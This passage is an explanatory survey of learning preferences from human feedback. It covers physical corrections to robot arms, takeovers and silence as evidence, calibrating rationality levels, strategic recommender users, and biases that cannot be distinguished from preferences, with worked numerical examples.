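| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After three pushes, the table weight is correct, but the robot has also wrongly learned that she likes coffee near her, half as much as she likes it low. Learned weights are useful because they carry over to new situations. A robot that someone has pushed down towards one table will also stay close to the next table. The false weight carries over too, so the robot will bring the next cup too close to her.

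The arm swings the same way on every push, so the false weight stays half the size of the true one however many times she pushes. The errors would roughly cancel out if the arm swung towards her on some pushes and away from her on others. Treating her as a noisier user doesn't help either, because it lowers the learning rate, which shrinks both weights by the same factor.

Unlike someone who rates recorded clips, she can see the mistake while the robot is still moving. She can push the cup away, which lowers the false weight, but that takes extra effort and works only if she notices. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated a person whose corrections tended to pull the cup towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot at 5.24 points in time on average, and spent part of the task undoing what the robot had wrongly learned. When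 the robot used a rule designed to ignore accidental changes, the average fell to 3.56.

A push that undoes an earlier one may show only that the robot overreacted to the earlier push, but the update rule treats every push as separate evidence about the person's goal. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from the connections between pushes instead.

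### One feature at a time

The rule that lowered the average to 3.56 comes from a 2018 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues. The robot assumes that each push is meant to change only one feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the coffee example, every push changes closeness to the table more than closeness to the person, so the weights end up at their correct values, 0.5 and 0. Someone who wants to change both features can still do so with separate pushes.

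This rule fails when the largest change isn't the intended one. If a push lowers the cup slightly but tilts it a lot, the robot learns about the tilt and ignores the height. Which change counts as largest also depends on how the designer scales the features, since centimetres of height and degrees of tilt can't be compared directly. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to be equally sensitive.

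They compared the two rules in a study with 12 people. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table shows how updating one weight at a time compared with updating all of them:

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.0001) |
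| Height error in the final learned path | Larger (p < 0.001) | Smaller (p < 0.0001) |
| Angle error in the final learned path | Smaller | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The new rule protected the cup's angle when it was already correct, but made the height harder to fix. A likely reason is that some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot discarded the part of the push that the person meant. Losey and colleagues conclude that the rule helps when people have several things to correct, and that its value in simpler tasks is unclear.

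Participants thought they had less to undo with the robot that used the new rule (p < 0.01), though they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it. The researchers had told them how each robot would interpret their pushes, so some may have tried to change one thing at a time, which an ordinary owner wouldn't know to do.

Neither rule can account for a reason for pushing that the designer left out. If the person is moving the cup away from her laptop but the robot has no feature for laptops, it may conclude that she wants the cup further from her body. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use effort to detect such cases. If an easier push would have changed the known features in the same way, she was probably trying to do something else, and the robot should learn little from her push. They report that this method reduced unintended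 learning in a study with a real robot arm. It could also lead the robot to disregard people who are clumsy or push harder than they need to.

### Takeovers happen when something is already wrong

People who supervise a self-driving car or a remote robot often take full control instead of making small corrections. They do this when the robot behaves worse than they will tolerate, so recordings of takeovers contain a far higher share of bad behaviour than the robot's ordinary work does.

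Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, give the example of an expert teaching a car to race. She watches it drive, takes over when it starts to skid off the track, steers it back and returns control, so nearly everything she demonstrates is a recovery. They argue that HG-DAgger, an earlier algorithm that learns only from the periods when the human is driving, learns how to recover but not how to avoid trouble. A learner that inferred the expert's preferences from where she drove would make the worse mistake of concluding that she prefers driving near the edge of the track.

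Selection of this kind can be useful when a robot only needs to learn a skill. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) observes that people tend to take over when a robot arm is struggling to get into a bottleneck, a difficult part of the task, and return control once it is through. Its algorithm treats the takeovers as an implicit reward signal and weights the training data to concentrate learning on the parts where the robot has trouble. However, the number of takeovers is a misleading measure of what people value. If a robot often drops a spoon and once nearly drops a baby, people will take over more often for the spoon, even though they care far more about the baby.

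### What it means when nobody intervenes

Spencer and colleagues try to correct the selection by also learning from the time when the expert doesn't intervene. They assume that she considers some states and actions "good enough", leaves the robot alone as long as it stays within them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. Their algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning, estimates a cost for every action in every state, and each recording constrains those costs in one of these ways:

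| Part of the recording | What the algorithm assumes | Constraint on the estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives and the expert does nothing | The action was good enough | At or below a threshold |
| The last stretch before a takeover | The action was bad | Above the threshold |
| The expert drives | Her action was the best available | Lower than for any other action in that state |

The algorithm can also mark the first moments after a takeover as bad, because the expert may be steering well from a position the robot should never have reached. It then updates the costs to reduce violations of these constraints, lets the robot drive again and adds the new recordings to the old ones. In driving tasks in simulation and on a real robot, it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving.

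A cost below the threshold incurs no penalty, so the algorithm need not distinguish a path the expert loves from one she barely tolerates. If she would take over only when the car is more than a metre from the middle of the track, her not intervening is consistent with a preference for any line within that metre. Spencer and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they want a robot that people don't need to correct, but it would matter more if the aim were to learn where she prefers to drive.

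They also prove that the best policy found during training does nearly as well as the best single policy in hindsight, and that the gap shrinks with more rounds. But the proof measures performance by how well a policy satisfies the constraints. If silence did not always mean approval, more training makes the algorithm better at satisfying constraints that are partly wrong.

Silence can also mean that the person is distracted, or that she trusts the robot enough to stop watching. Suppose a car takes a corner either well or badly, and the learner starts by assigning each a probability of 50%. The driver takes over whenever she sees it go badly, but she is watching only half of the time. The car takes the corner once and she does nothing. A learner that treats silence as approval then assigns a probability of 100% to the car having done well, but the correct probability is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or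 67%.

If her attention on each lap is independent of the others, ten silent laps raise that probability to 99.9%, because she is very unlikely to have missed ten bad corners in a row. But if she decided at the start of the session whether to watch at all, the probability is still 67% after ten laps or a thousand. In that case, a learner that counts each silent lap as new evidence becomes overconfident.

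Trust makes this worse because it depends on the robot's record. An owner whose car has driven well for a month has less reason to watch it, so her silence becomes weaker evidence just as the learner collects more of it. This is another form of policy-dependent feedback, and it also occurs when people approve or interrupt the steps of a coding agent. Spencer and colleagues leave trust, the expert's state of mind and differences between experts to future work. Other researchers have begun to study how a robot's competence affects people's corrections, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites two such studies from 2024 and 2025.

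The alternative is to model the decision to intervene. A simple model can reuse the earlier acceptance rule, replacing the action's value with the gain from taking over and the standard with the effort of taking over. If the gain is 1 and the effort is 2, the person takes over only 27% of the time, and treating silence as approval would label the robot's action good enough in the other 73% of cases. As with acceptances, the learner can infer only the difference between gain and effort from takeovers alone. It could estimate the effort from situations where the gain is already known.

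*MILE* (2025), short for Model-based Intervention Learning, follows this general approach. It trains a model of both when people intervene and what they do when they take over, and uses that model to train the robot's policy. This avoids assuming that people intervene the moment a robot does something they don't like. However, the model's predictions depend only on the current state, while people may deliberately wait for a robot to fail in a way they can still fix. For example, someone might let a robot drop a plastic cup to see what happens, even though they don't want it to drop cups.

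*MILE* also assumes that people have an accurate picture of the robot's policy. A supervisor may take the wheel because she wrongly expects the car to miss a turn, or leave it alone because she wrongly expects the car to brake. The experiments with false beliefs suggest that such mistakes are common enough to matter. Modelling the decision to intervene is still the better approach if the designer can check the model, for example by recording whether the supervisor was looking at the road. Without such a check, the designer has to choose an untested model of her attention, and treating silence as approval is an extreme example of one.

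### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Steering a robot through a task is often harder than choosing between two finished routes, so a person may demonstrate poorly but choose reliably. Yet designers usually assume the same rationality level, β, for both kinds of feedback, often setting it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this assumption matters.

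In a calibration session, participants receive a known reward function, such as points for each colour of tile on a grid, and give feedback as if it were their own. For each kind of feedback, the program estimates β by finding the value that makes the participants' feedback most likely. It then uses that value to infer rewards that it doesn't know.

Using one value of β for all types of feedback can fail. Suppose a learner considers two possible preferences equally likely. While demonstrating a task, a person clumsily takes a route that is 5 points worse than the alternative under her true preference, but 5 points better under the other. She then correctly answers four comparisons between options 1 point apart, which the other preference would rank in the opposite order. With β set to 1 for all feedback, the demonstration outweighs the answers, and the learner gives her true preference a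 probability of only 27%. If β is 0.1 for demonstrations and still 1 for comparisons, that probability rises to 97%.

Setting β too low does less damage than setting it too high, which can make the learner confident in the wrong answer after one mistake. If she had also demonstrated the right route, and the learner used a β of 0.1 for everything, it would give her true preference a probability of 71%, which is too cautious but still favours the right answer.

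Ghosal and colleagues support this with a proof. If a person chooses something worse than the best option, the probability of her choice under her true reward function is at most

exp(−β × shortfall)

where β is the learner's value and the shortfall is how much worse her choice was. For a mistake of 1 point, the limit is 37% when β is 1, but only 0.7% when β is 5. A learner that assumes too high a β therefore treats an ordinary slip as strong evidence against the truth.

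They also claim that if a person always makes the best choice, no other reward function makes her choices more likely than her true one does, whatever β the learner assumes. In their proof, they overlook that the denominator of the Boltzmann rule depends on the reward function too. If two options are worth 1 and 0 to her, rewards of 2 and 0 make her choice of the better one more likely (88% instead of 73% at β = 1). Those rewards still rank the options correctly, and the advice to err toward a low β doesn't depend on the flawed claim.

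In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, estimating β helped most when people were very noisy, and worked almost as well as knowing the true value. It also helped with some systematic errors. For example, when simulated demonstrators were both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moments, an agent with β fixed at 1 missed 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour because it had learned the wrong reward function. The agent missed 11% when it estimated β, and 5% when it had a perfect model of the demonstrators' errors.

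Estimating β made little difference for demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. That makes sense, since someone who avoids a safe ledge because they think it is icy isn't behaving randomly. Setting β too low made the learned reward values less accurate, even when the agent performed just as well. That matters more to a designer who wants to know what people value, and not only to train an agent.

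For stops, Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the robot's whole planned path in advance. They apply the Boltzmann rule to every point at which she could end it, from before the first step to after the last, so not stopping the robot is evidence too. Suppose a plan earns 1 point, then loses 3, then earns 1. Stopping after the first step is best, and at β = 1 the person does so 64% of the time and lets the robot finish 9% of the time. At β = 3, she lets it finish only 0.2% of the time. If she lets it finish because she wasn't watching, the learner will infer that she didn't mind losing the 3 points, and will do so far more confidently at the higher β.

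Estimating β improved learning from the stops of short-sighted simulated people only slightly, and not significantly, whereas it clearly improved learning from demonstrations and comparisons.

The choice of β also affects which type of feedback a robot should ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even though β was the same for both types of feedback. A comparison limits the person to two options, which the robot can choose so that either answer is useful, while a noisy demonstrator has many more ways to do something uninformative.

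In the user study, seven people aged 21 to 58 each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions, using a deliberately slippery control for the demonstrations. The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Calibrating β this way improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small and included no stops or physical corrections, so it doesn't show how well calibration works for either.

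Calibration also assumes that people will be as careful later as they were during the calibration session, which seems doubtful for interruptions. Someone who has just agreed to supervise a robot for an experiment will probably watch it closely, so the estimated β will be high. After the robot has driven well for a month, she may be reading her messages instead. The old estimate will then be too high, and overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it.

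## Recommender users who choose with future recommendations in mind

A person who pushes a robot arm usually wants to fix what the arm is doing at that moment, but someone who skips a song on a streaming service may care more about the songs that come after it. She might like the song but expect that playing it to the end will make the service recommend twenty more by the same band.

Developers of recommender systems usually assume that a user's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that picked it, as Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) point out in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. The assumption fails for *strategic* users, who click both to get something now and to tell the algorithm what they want later.

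Impulsive clicks can also mislead a recommender, but for a different reason than strategic ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. This guest would have eaten the chips even if the host hadn't been paying attention, whereas a strategic guest would leave chips she likes because the host is watching.

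Impulsive and strategic choices are hard to tell apart in a log of clicks, but they would respond differently if a streaming service announced that it would stop learning from skips. The impulsive user would carry on as before, while the strategic user would no longer have a reason to skip songs she likes.

### A music player with random songs

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for strategic behaviour by changing what people believed about an algorithm without changing how it made recommendations. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions, and analysed data from 657 of them. The player picked songs at random, so participants' behaviour did not affect which songs came next.

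Half of the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end. The other half heard only that the researchers wanted to learn what music people in general like. In the first session, everyone was supposed to use the player as they would use Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. A third group got no such information. The table shows the average effects on behaviour in the second session:

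| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within 5 seconds | Clicks on pause, back and similar controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing that likes matter, against no information | +2.9 (p < 0.001) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Hearing that listening time matters, against no information | −3.0 (p < 0.001) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Expecting recommendations, against not expecting them | +3.6 (p < 0.001) | +3.0 (p = 0.009) | +6.9 (p = 0.04) |

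People who heard that likes matter rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who heard that listening time matters. A platform that switched its algorithm from listening time to likes could see ratings nearly double and conclude that users were enjoying its recommendations more, even though the songs were no better.

Participants may have done what the instructions seemed to ask for. Cen and colleagues reply that they never mentioned the pause and back buttons, yet people who expected recommendations used them more. This answers the objection well for the effect of expecting recommendations, but less well for the effect of the information about likes. A strategic person should respond more strongly to that information if she expects recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. People who expected none apparently adjusted their ratings about as much. They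 may have been following instructions or habits from other platforms, or trying to help the algorithm, as people did in the ultimatum game when they trained an AI that only others would face.

Better evidence of self-interest comes from who responded most. Expecting recommendations led people who used music recommenders more than once a week to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among the rest (p = 0.03 for the difference).

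But participants could have given more ratings because they rated honestly and took more trouble over it, so the counts alone aren't evidence of false ratings. That evidence comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted to hear similar songs. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from songs they like, so that similar ones don't fill their feed. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts.

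About 47% of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use, but this figure is very rough. The question gave examples of such behaviour, and ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, whose results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

### Skipping the mainstream

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 TikTok users in the United States. About 60% said they do things to influence their future feed. One presses "like" on animal videos and comedy they don't enjoy whenever their feed gets too dark. When asked what they would do if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, only 28 said they would watch different things. Of those, 10 mainly wanted to watch videos they would not like to be associated with, and the other 18 were thinking of how their viewing would affect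 their feed, or wanted to explore.

People can have odd theories about what an algorithm infers from the videos they watch. When asked what they would watch in order to see less make-up content, most participants chose American football in one scenario and weightlifting in another. Over half explained their choices by traditional ideas of what men and women like. A learner that took these choices at face value would infer that the participants like weightlifting.

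Haupt and colleagues use a simple model to show how strategic behaviour can hurt minorities. During a trial phase, the platform shows a new user various videos and records what she watches, then settles on one type of video for her. Some videos appeal only to a majority of users, some only to a minority, and mainstream ones to both. The platform assumes that people in the trial phase simply watch what they like.

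Suppose a minority user likes 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of minority ones, and each video she likes is worth 1 point. The trial is so short that she would watch only 0.3 videos of each type on average, so the mainstream ones are worth about 0.3 points to her. But she has a 19% chance of watching a mainstream video and no minority video, in which case the platform would classify her as part of the majority. If later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial, she loses 1.8 points when this happens, or 0.35 on average, which is more than she gains from watching mainstream videos. She therefore does better to skip them, and the platform wrongly infers that minority users dislike mainstream videos, when they like 90% of them.

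In the published example, minority users also watch minority videos that they don't like. Some of the survey's respondents described doing this, but it doesn't follow from the example's assumptions, because a user who avoids all other videos is already certain to get minority videos.

Haupt and colleagues propose an *automatic incognito mode* as one remedy. The platform promises not to learn from mainstream videos, so the minority user can watch them without affecting her recommendations. The platform loses some evidence about her, and the promise works only if she believes it.

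They also suggest that platforms can take explicit feedback such as likes and follows at face value, because users don't have to give up anything they enjoy to provide it. The Blink-182 listener is a counterexample. Giving a false like takes less effort than sitting through a song you dislike, so likes may well be a less reliable sign of what users enjoy than listening time.

### Deciding to start and failing to stop

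Impulse and strategy can also occur in the same person. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2". After each item, system 1 moves on to the next one with probability p, regardless of what system 2 wants. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

Suppose system 2 wants five items per visit on average. Each is worth 2 points to the user, and she could have spent the time any item takes on something else worth 1 point. If p is 0.5, system 1 adds an average of one unwanted item, which is worth nothing to her, so a visit lasts 6 items and leaves her 4 points better off. If the platform then switches to more gripping items and p rises to 0.8, system 1 adds four unwanted items. Visits now last 9 items but leave her only 1 point better off. Once p exceeds about 0.83, visiting makes her worse off, and system 2 foresees this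 and stops visiting. A platform that treats longer visits as a sign of happier users would mistake the change for an improvement until she left, even if its only aim was to please her.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it would take for such a user to steer the algorithm. In this version of the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommended item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm maximises engagement. One example is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her.

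Suppose the singer holds her attention for 10 steps and calm music for 4. If she plays the singer with probability f whenever the algorithm recommends it, each recommendation produces 10f steps of engagement on average. Calm music, which she always plays, produces 4. An algorithm that knows this about her will prefer calm music only if

10 × f < 4

so she has to play the singer less than 40% of the time. If she plays the singer any more often than that, the algorithm gets at least as much engagement by recommending the singer, even if it has worked out exactly what kind of user she is.

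She does enjoy the singer, so she loses some enjoyment when she refuses. Suppose the singer is worth 9 points to her and calm music is worth 10. If she plays the singer 30% of the times the algorithm recommends it, she gives up an average of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 points per recommendation.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

At the start of a session, the algorithm has no information about whether the user wants to work or to enjoy the singer, so its first recommendation depends on what other users do. Suppose some users always refuse the singer, and all the others play whatever the algorithm recommends. An algorithm that optimizes only its next recommendation then starts with calm music if more than 60% of users always refuse the singer. In that case, the person who wants to work doesn't have to give anything up.

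If there are fewer of them, the algorithm starts with the singer, and she has to decide whether to refuse. Refusing costs her 9 points. But the model assumes that people who prefer the singer never refuse, so one refusal is enough to identify her, and the algorithm recommends calm music from then on. She gains 1 point at each later step, so she needs 9 of them to make up for the refusal. Counting the first step, she has to plan more than 10 steps ahead for refusing to be worthwhile. In general,

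critical horizon = value of valued item / (value of valued item − value of tempting item)

A user's planning horizon here is 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is her discount factor for later rewards, so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. Shirali uses the critical horizon to measure the *burden of alignment*, which is how much foresight users need to get an algorithm to serve their interests.

| Value of tempting item | Value of valued item | Critical horizon |
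|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 steps |
| 8 | 10 | 5 steps |
| 9 | 10 | 10 steps |
| 9.9 | 10 | 100 steps |

A user whose horizon is shorter than this always plays the singer. This maximises engagement, which is the algorithm's objective, but doesn't steer the algorithm towards her interests. She loses 1 point at every step until the session ends, while a user with a longer horizon takes a single loss when she refuses and then gets what she wants.

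Users may suffer little harm even when the critical horizon is long. The horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good, and a user who never steers the algorithm then loses very little per step. In the last row of the table, she loses only 0.1 points.

### A button that shows disinterest

A user who refuses a song to influence later recommendations has to give up hearing it. Shirali considers what would happen if the user could also press a button to show that she isn't interested, which takes little effort.

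Suppose she loses 0.6 points by pressing the button. She can then press it and still play the singer just under 40% of the time, so the first step is worth about 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 = 3 points instead of 0. That leaves her 6 points behind someone who simply plays the singer. She needs 6 later steps to catch up, so the critical horizon falls from 10 steps to 7.

Pressing the button reveals what kind of user she is, but doesn't change what the algorithm maximises, so she still has to stay below 40%. The message is credible because the model assumes that nobody presses the button for the item they like best, not because pressing it carries a penalty. With no penalty, the critical horizon would fall further, to 6.4 steps, and with a penalty of 3.6 points or more, the button wouldn't help.

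Incognito mode and the button both let people separate what they watch from what they tell the platform they want. Incognito mode lets them watch something without asking for more of it, and the button lets them ask for less of something without having to skip it every time.

### What the model leaves out

Shirali's results are mathematical, and nobody has measured the critical horizon of real users. The model also assumes that the algorithm knows how often each type of user engages with each item, which is why a single refusal is so informative.

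On a real platform, people who want to hear the singer sometimes skip a song too. Suppose they skip 20% of the time, and 10% of users want calm music and always refuse the singer. After one refusal, the probability that a user wants calm music is 36%, so an algorithm that considers only the next recommendation would still recommend the singer. After a second refusal, the probability is 74% and the algorithm switches to calm music. The strategic user has then given up 18 points instead of 9, so the critical horizon roughly doubles, to about 20 steps.

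Users also need to know how the algorithm will respond. Someone who thinks it learns only from likes might play the singer all day but avoid the like button. The experiment by Cen and colleagues suggests that such beliefs affect what people do, and the TikTok survey suggests that people often have to guess how the algorithm works.

The assumption that system 2 fully controls the decision to engage is also doubtful, because many platforms play the next item automatically. If impulse alone made the user start the singer's songs half the time, she could never get below 40%, however far ahead she planned.

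Finally, the model assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout a session. Shirali allows the same person to want calm music at work and the singer in the evening, but only if these are separate sessions. If she finishes work and leaves the player running, her earlier refusals will keep the singer away when she would like to hear it. (The model also sets aside systems that change what users want.)

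### Opposite errors from the same behaviour

The algorithm in Shirali's model has the correct probability that each user wants calm music, but it maximises something other than what users value. The errors arise when a learner treats the same behaviour as a direct measure of what people value.

The short-sighted user plays the singer for 10 steps and calm music for 4. A learner that equates time with value infers that the singer is worth two and a half times as much to her as calm music, when she slightly prefers calm music. The user who plans further ahead refuses the singer, and the learner infers that the singer is worth nothing to her, when the singer is worth 9 points. Even if she uses the button and plays the singer 40% of the time, the acceptance rule with a standard of 0 gives a value of −0.4, which implies that she likes the singer less than silence.

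Correcting one error can make the other worse. To correct for impulsive users, a platform might give less weight to time spent on gripping content. This would improve its estimates for those users, but strategic users already hold back from that content, so the platform would underestimate its value to them even more. Averaging over both kinds of user doesn't help, because the result depends on how many of each there are and may describe neither.

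Comparing a user's normal and private listening could separate strategy from impulse. A private mode removes the strategic reason to refuse a song, but doesn't make anyone less impulsive. If a user skips the singer's songs on her normal account but plays them in private, she probably skipped them to influence her recommendations. If she plays them in both and later says she wishes she hadn't, impulse is the better explanation. However, a platform that recorded private listening for this comparison would break its promise of privacy, and users who found out would have a reason to behave strategically in private mode too. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who agree to share their private listening with the researchers but not with the platform.

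## A model of a user whose bias cannot be told apart from preference

A listener's private account can help separate strategy from impulse, but a designer often has only one record of what someone chose. Two explanations may fit that record equally well, however long it grows. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for a user who repeatedly chooses between options and misjudges their outcomes.

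Suppose a user has two question-answering tools. Tool A answers correctly 20% of the time and tool B 60% of the time, but she has to find this out by using them. An assistant sees which tool she opens for each question and tries to infer how much better she finds one than the other. It doesn't see whether the answers are right, or whether she thinks they are. (Biechy and colleagues hide the user's own verdicts from the assistant partly because learning from them could lead it to reinforce her bias.)

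### How the user learns

This kind of problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different unknown rates. The user wants to keep using the tool that has done better so far, but she also needs to try the other one in case it is better than it has looked. *Thompson sampling*, a standard strategy for bandits, balances the two:

1. For each tool, the user has a belief about how often it is right. The belief covers a wide range of values if she has rarely used the tool and a narrow range if she has used it a lot.
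2. Before each question, she draws one value at random from each belief and opens the tool with the higher value.
3. She looks at the answer and updates her belief about that tool by Bayes' rule.

In this model, the user's belief about each tool consists of two counts, its successes and its failures, including a few imaginary ones that stand for her initial opinion. With 5 successes and 1 failure, she expects the tool to be right 5/6 of the time. A tool she has rarely used still gets a high draw now and then, so she keeps checking it, but in the long run she nearly always uses the tool that seems better.

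The user in the model does all of this perfectly, except that she sometimes misperceives the answer in step 3.

### Two users with the same picks

Let u be the probability that a right answer looks right to her, and v the probability that a wrong answer looks right. If a tool is really right with probability μ, it seems right with probability

perceived rate = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Suppose she recognises every right answer (u = 1) but mistakes half of the wrong ones for right ones (v = 0.5). Tool A then seems right to her 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time, and tool B seems right to her 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the time.

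Now imagine an unbiased user whose tools really are right 60% and 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' picks have exactly the same probabilities:

1. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to open tool A first.
2. Whichever tool they open, they are equally likely to record a success: 60% for A and 80% for B.
3. If they have made the same pick and recorded the same outcome, they now hold the same beliefs. They are therefore equally likely to open tool A next.
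4. The argument repeats for every later question, so any sequence of picks is as likely to come from one user as from the other.

The assistant's evidence therefore never favours either explanation. If it starts 50% sure that the user is biased, it is still 50% sure after a million picks. Any method of guessing will be wrong at least half the time about one of the two users. The proof works for any strategy that uses only what the user has perceived, not just Thompson sampling.

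Biechy and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated histories of each kind, with up to 800 picks per history. The classifiers were right 50% of the time, as the theorem requires. An observer that also saw the true outcomes could tell the users apart, so the problem arises only because the assistant doesn't know how good the tools are. If the assistant knew that tool A was right only 20% of the time, it could notice that the user was slow to give up on that tool.

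### What the assistant gets wrong

The perceived rate equals v + (u − v) × μ, so the distortion multiplies the gap between the tools by u − v. In the example, the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20, but tool B still looks better.

An assistant that only has to recommend the better tool will choose correctly. But suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the user and tool B costs 30 cents more per question. Tool B's extra right answers are worth 40 cents per question, so she should pay for it. An assistant that assumes she is unbiased will value those extra answers at 20 cents per question and recommend tool A.

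Other values of u and v can do more damage:

| u | v | Tool A (really 20%) seems | Tool B (really 60%) seems | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% | Correct |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 30% | Correct |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Lost |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 70% | 50% | Reversed |

A user with the values in the last row is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. This might happen if the wrong answers are worded more confidently. The ranking can also be wrong if she judges the tools differently. If she accepted three quarters of tool A's wrong answers but caught all of tool B's mistakes, A would seem right 80% of the time and B 60%. The same proof would still apply.

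Or she may not be making a mistake at all. If half of the imperfect answers are good enough for her, then 60% and 80% are the correct figures for how often each tool satisfies her. Her picks would again be the same.

### The confirmation trap

So far, the user's chance of missing a wrong answer has stayed the same. With *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, it depends on her opinion of the tool. Biechy and colleagues assume that such a user recognises every success, but recognises a failure with probability at most

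C × (1 − expected success rate)^p

where C is positive and p is greater than 1. If C is 1 and p is 2, a user who expects an option to succeed 67% of the time notices at most one failure in 9, and a user who expects 90% notices at most one in 100. She counts every failure she misses as a success. This makes her more confident, so she is even less likely to notice the next one.

Suppose an option fails half the time, and the user starts with the belief she would have after seeing 2 successes and 1 failure. If she keeps picking the option and notices failures as often as the formula allows, there is an 82% chance that she will never notice a failure.

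She might still switch to another option because she happens to draw a higher value for it. But Biechy and colleagues prove that if she initially thinks it unlikely that any alternative is close to perfect, there is a positive probability that she never switches. Her losses, compared with always picking the best option, then grow in proportion to the number of picks, whereas an unbiased user's losses grow only logarithmically.

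In one simulation, four options succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Users initially expected the first to succeed 67% of the time and each of the others 25%. In 1,643 of 4,000 runs (41%), the biased user picked the first option 1,000 times in a row without noticing a failure. The theory predicts 43% for an endless run. Over 1,000 picks, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. Both kinds of user started with the same beliefs, which favoured a mediocre option, but the unbiased users recovered.

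To an assistant, a trapped user seems to have a strong and stable preference for the mediocre option. Nobody has shown whether an assistant could detect this kind of bias from the user's picks alone. The impossibility proof assumes a fixed distortion, and Biechy and colleagues leave open the case where the distortion changes with the user's beliefs.

### Making an option fail on purpose

An assistant that can affect outcomes can also detect confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Suppose she starts as if she had already seen the option succeed 5 times and fail once. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed 5/22 of the time, or 23%, and will probably switch to something else. A user who misreads all 16 as successes expects it to succeed 21/22 of the time, or 95%, and keeps choosing it.

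Biechy and colleagues prove that the assistant can tell the two users apart with any desired accuracy by forcing the option to fail enough times, provided the biased user is confident enough in the option beforehand. In the strictest version of the test, the assistant also forces the user to keep picking the option, then checks whether she picks it again once she is free to choose. In a gentler version, it makes the option fail whenever she picks it and watches whether she stops.

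In simulations, the strict version took about 16 rounds to identify users with 95% accuracy, fewer than the 260 rounds the theorem would require for that level of separation. The gentler version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had an average of 9.6 forced failures, compared with 16.1 in the strict version.

However, the simulated user was extremely biased. C was 0.01 and p was 2, so she initially noticed only one failure in 3,600. With C at 4, she initially noticed one in 9, and the strict version took about 24 rounds, while the gentler one didn't reach the same accuracy within 600.

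The test can fail completely when the distortion is fixed. For example, the user in the second row of the table overlooks half of the right answers but notices every wrong one. Her picks match those of an unbiased user whose tools are right 10% and 30% of the time. Both users see a forced failure as a failure, so they keep behaving identically.

Forced failures do help in the original example, where the user mistakes half of the wrong answers for right ones. After 16 forced failures, she would count about 8 as successes and expect a 59% success rate, while the unbiased user would expect 23%. But the theorem doesn't specify how many failures the assistant would need in this case.

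Forced successes would reveal the bias of the user in the second row, because she would overlook half of them while the unbiased user would notice them all. Biechy and colleagues consider only forced failures, although forced successes would be much easier on the user. Forced successes wouldn't reveal confirmation bias, since a user with that bias already notices every success.

### Language models in both roles

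Biechy and colleagues also tried a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. When its input included only a user's picks, its accuracy stayed between 48.8% and 50.7%. When the input also included which outcomes had been forced failures, its accuracy reached 68% with the strict test and 55% with the gentler one.

The model's confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. It gave a biased user a higher score than an unbiased one 92% of the time at best, with the strict test. It could therefore rank users quite well, but was poor at setting the cutoff above which a user counts as biased.

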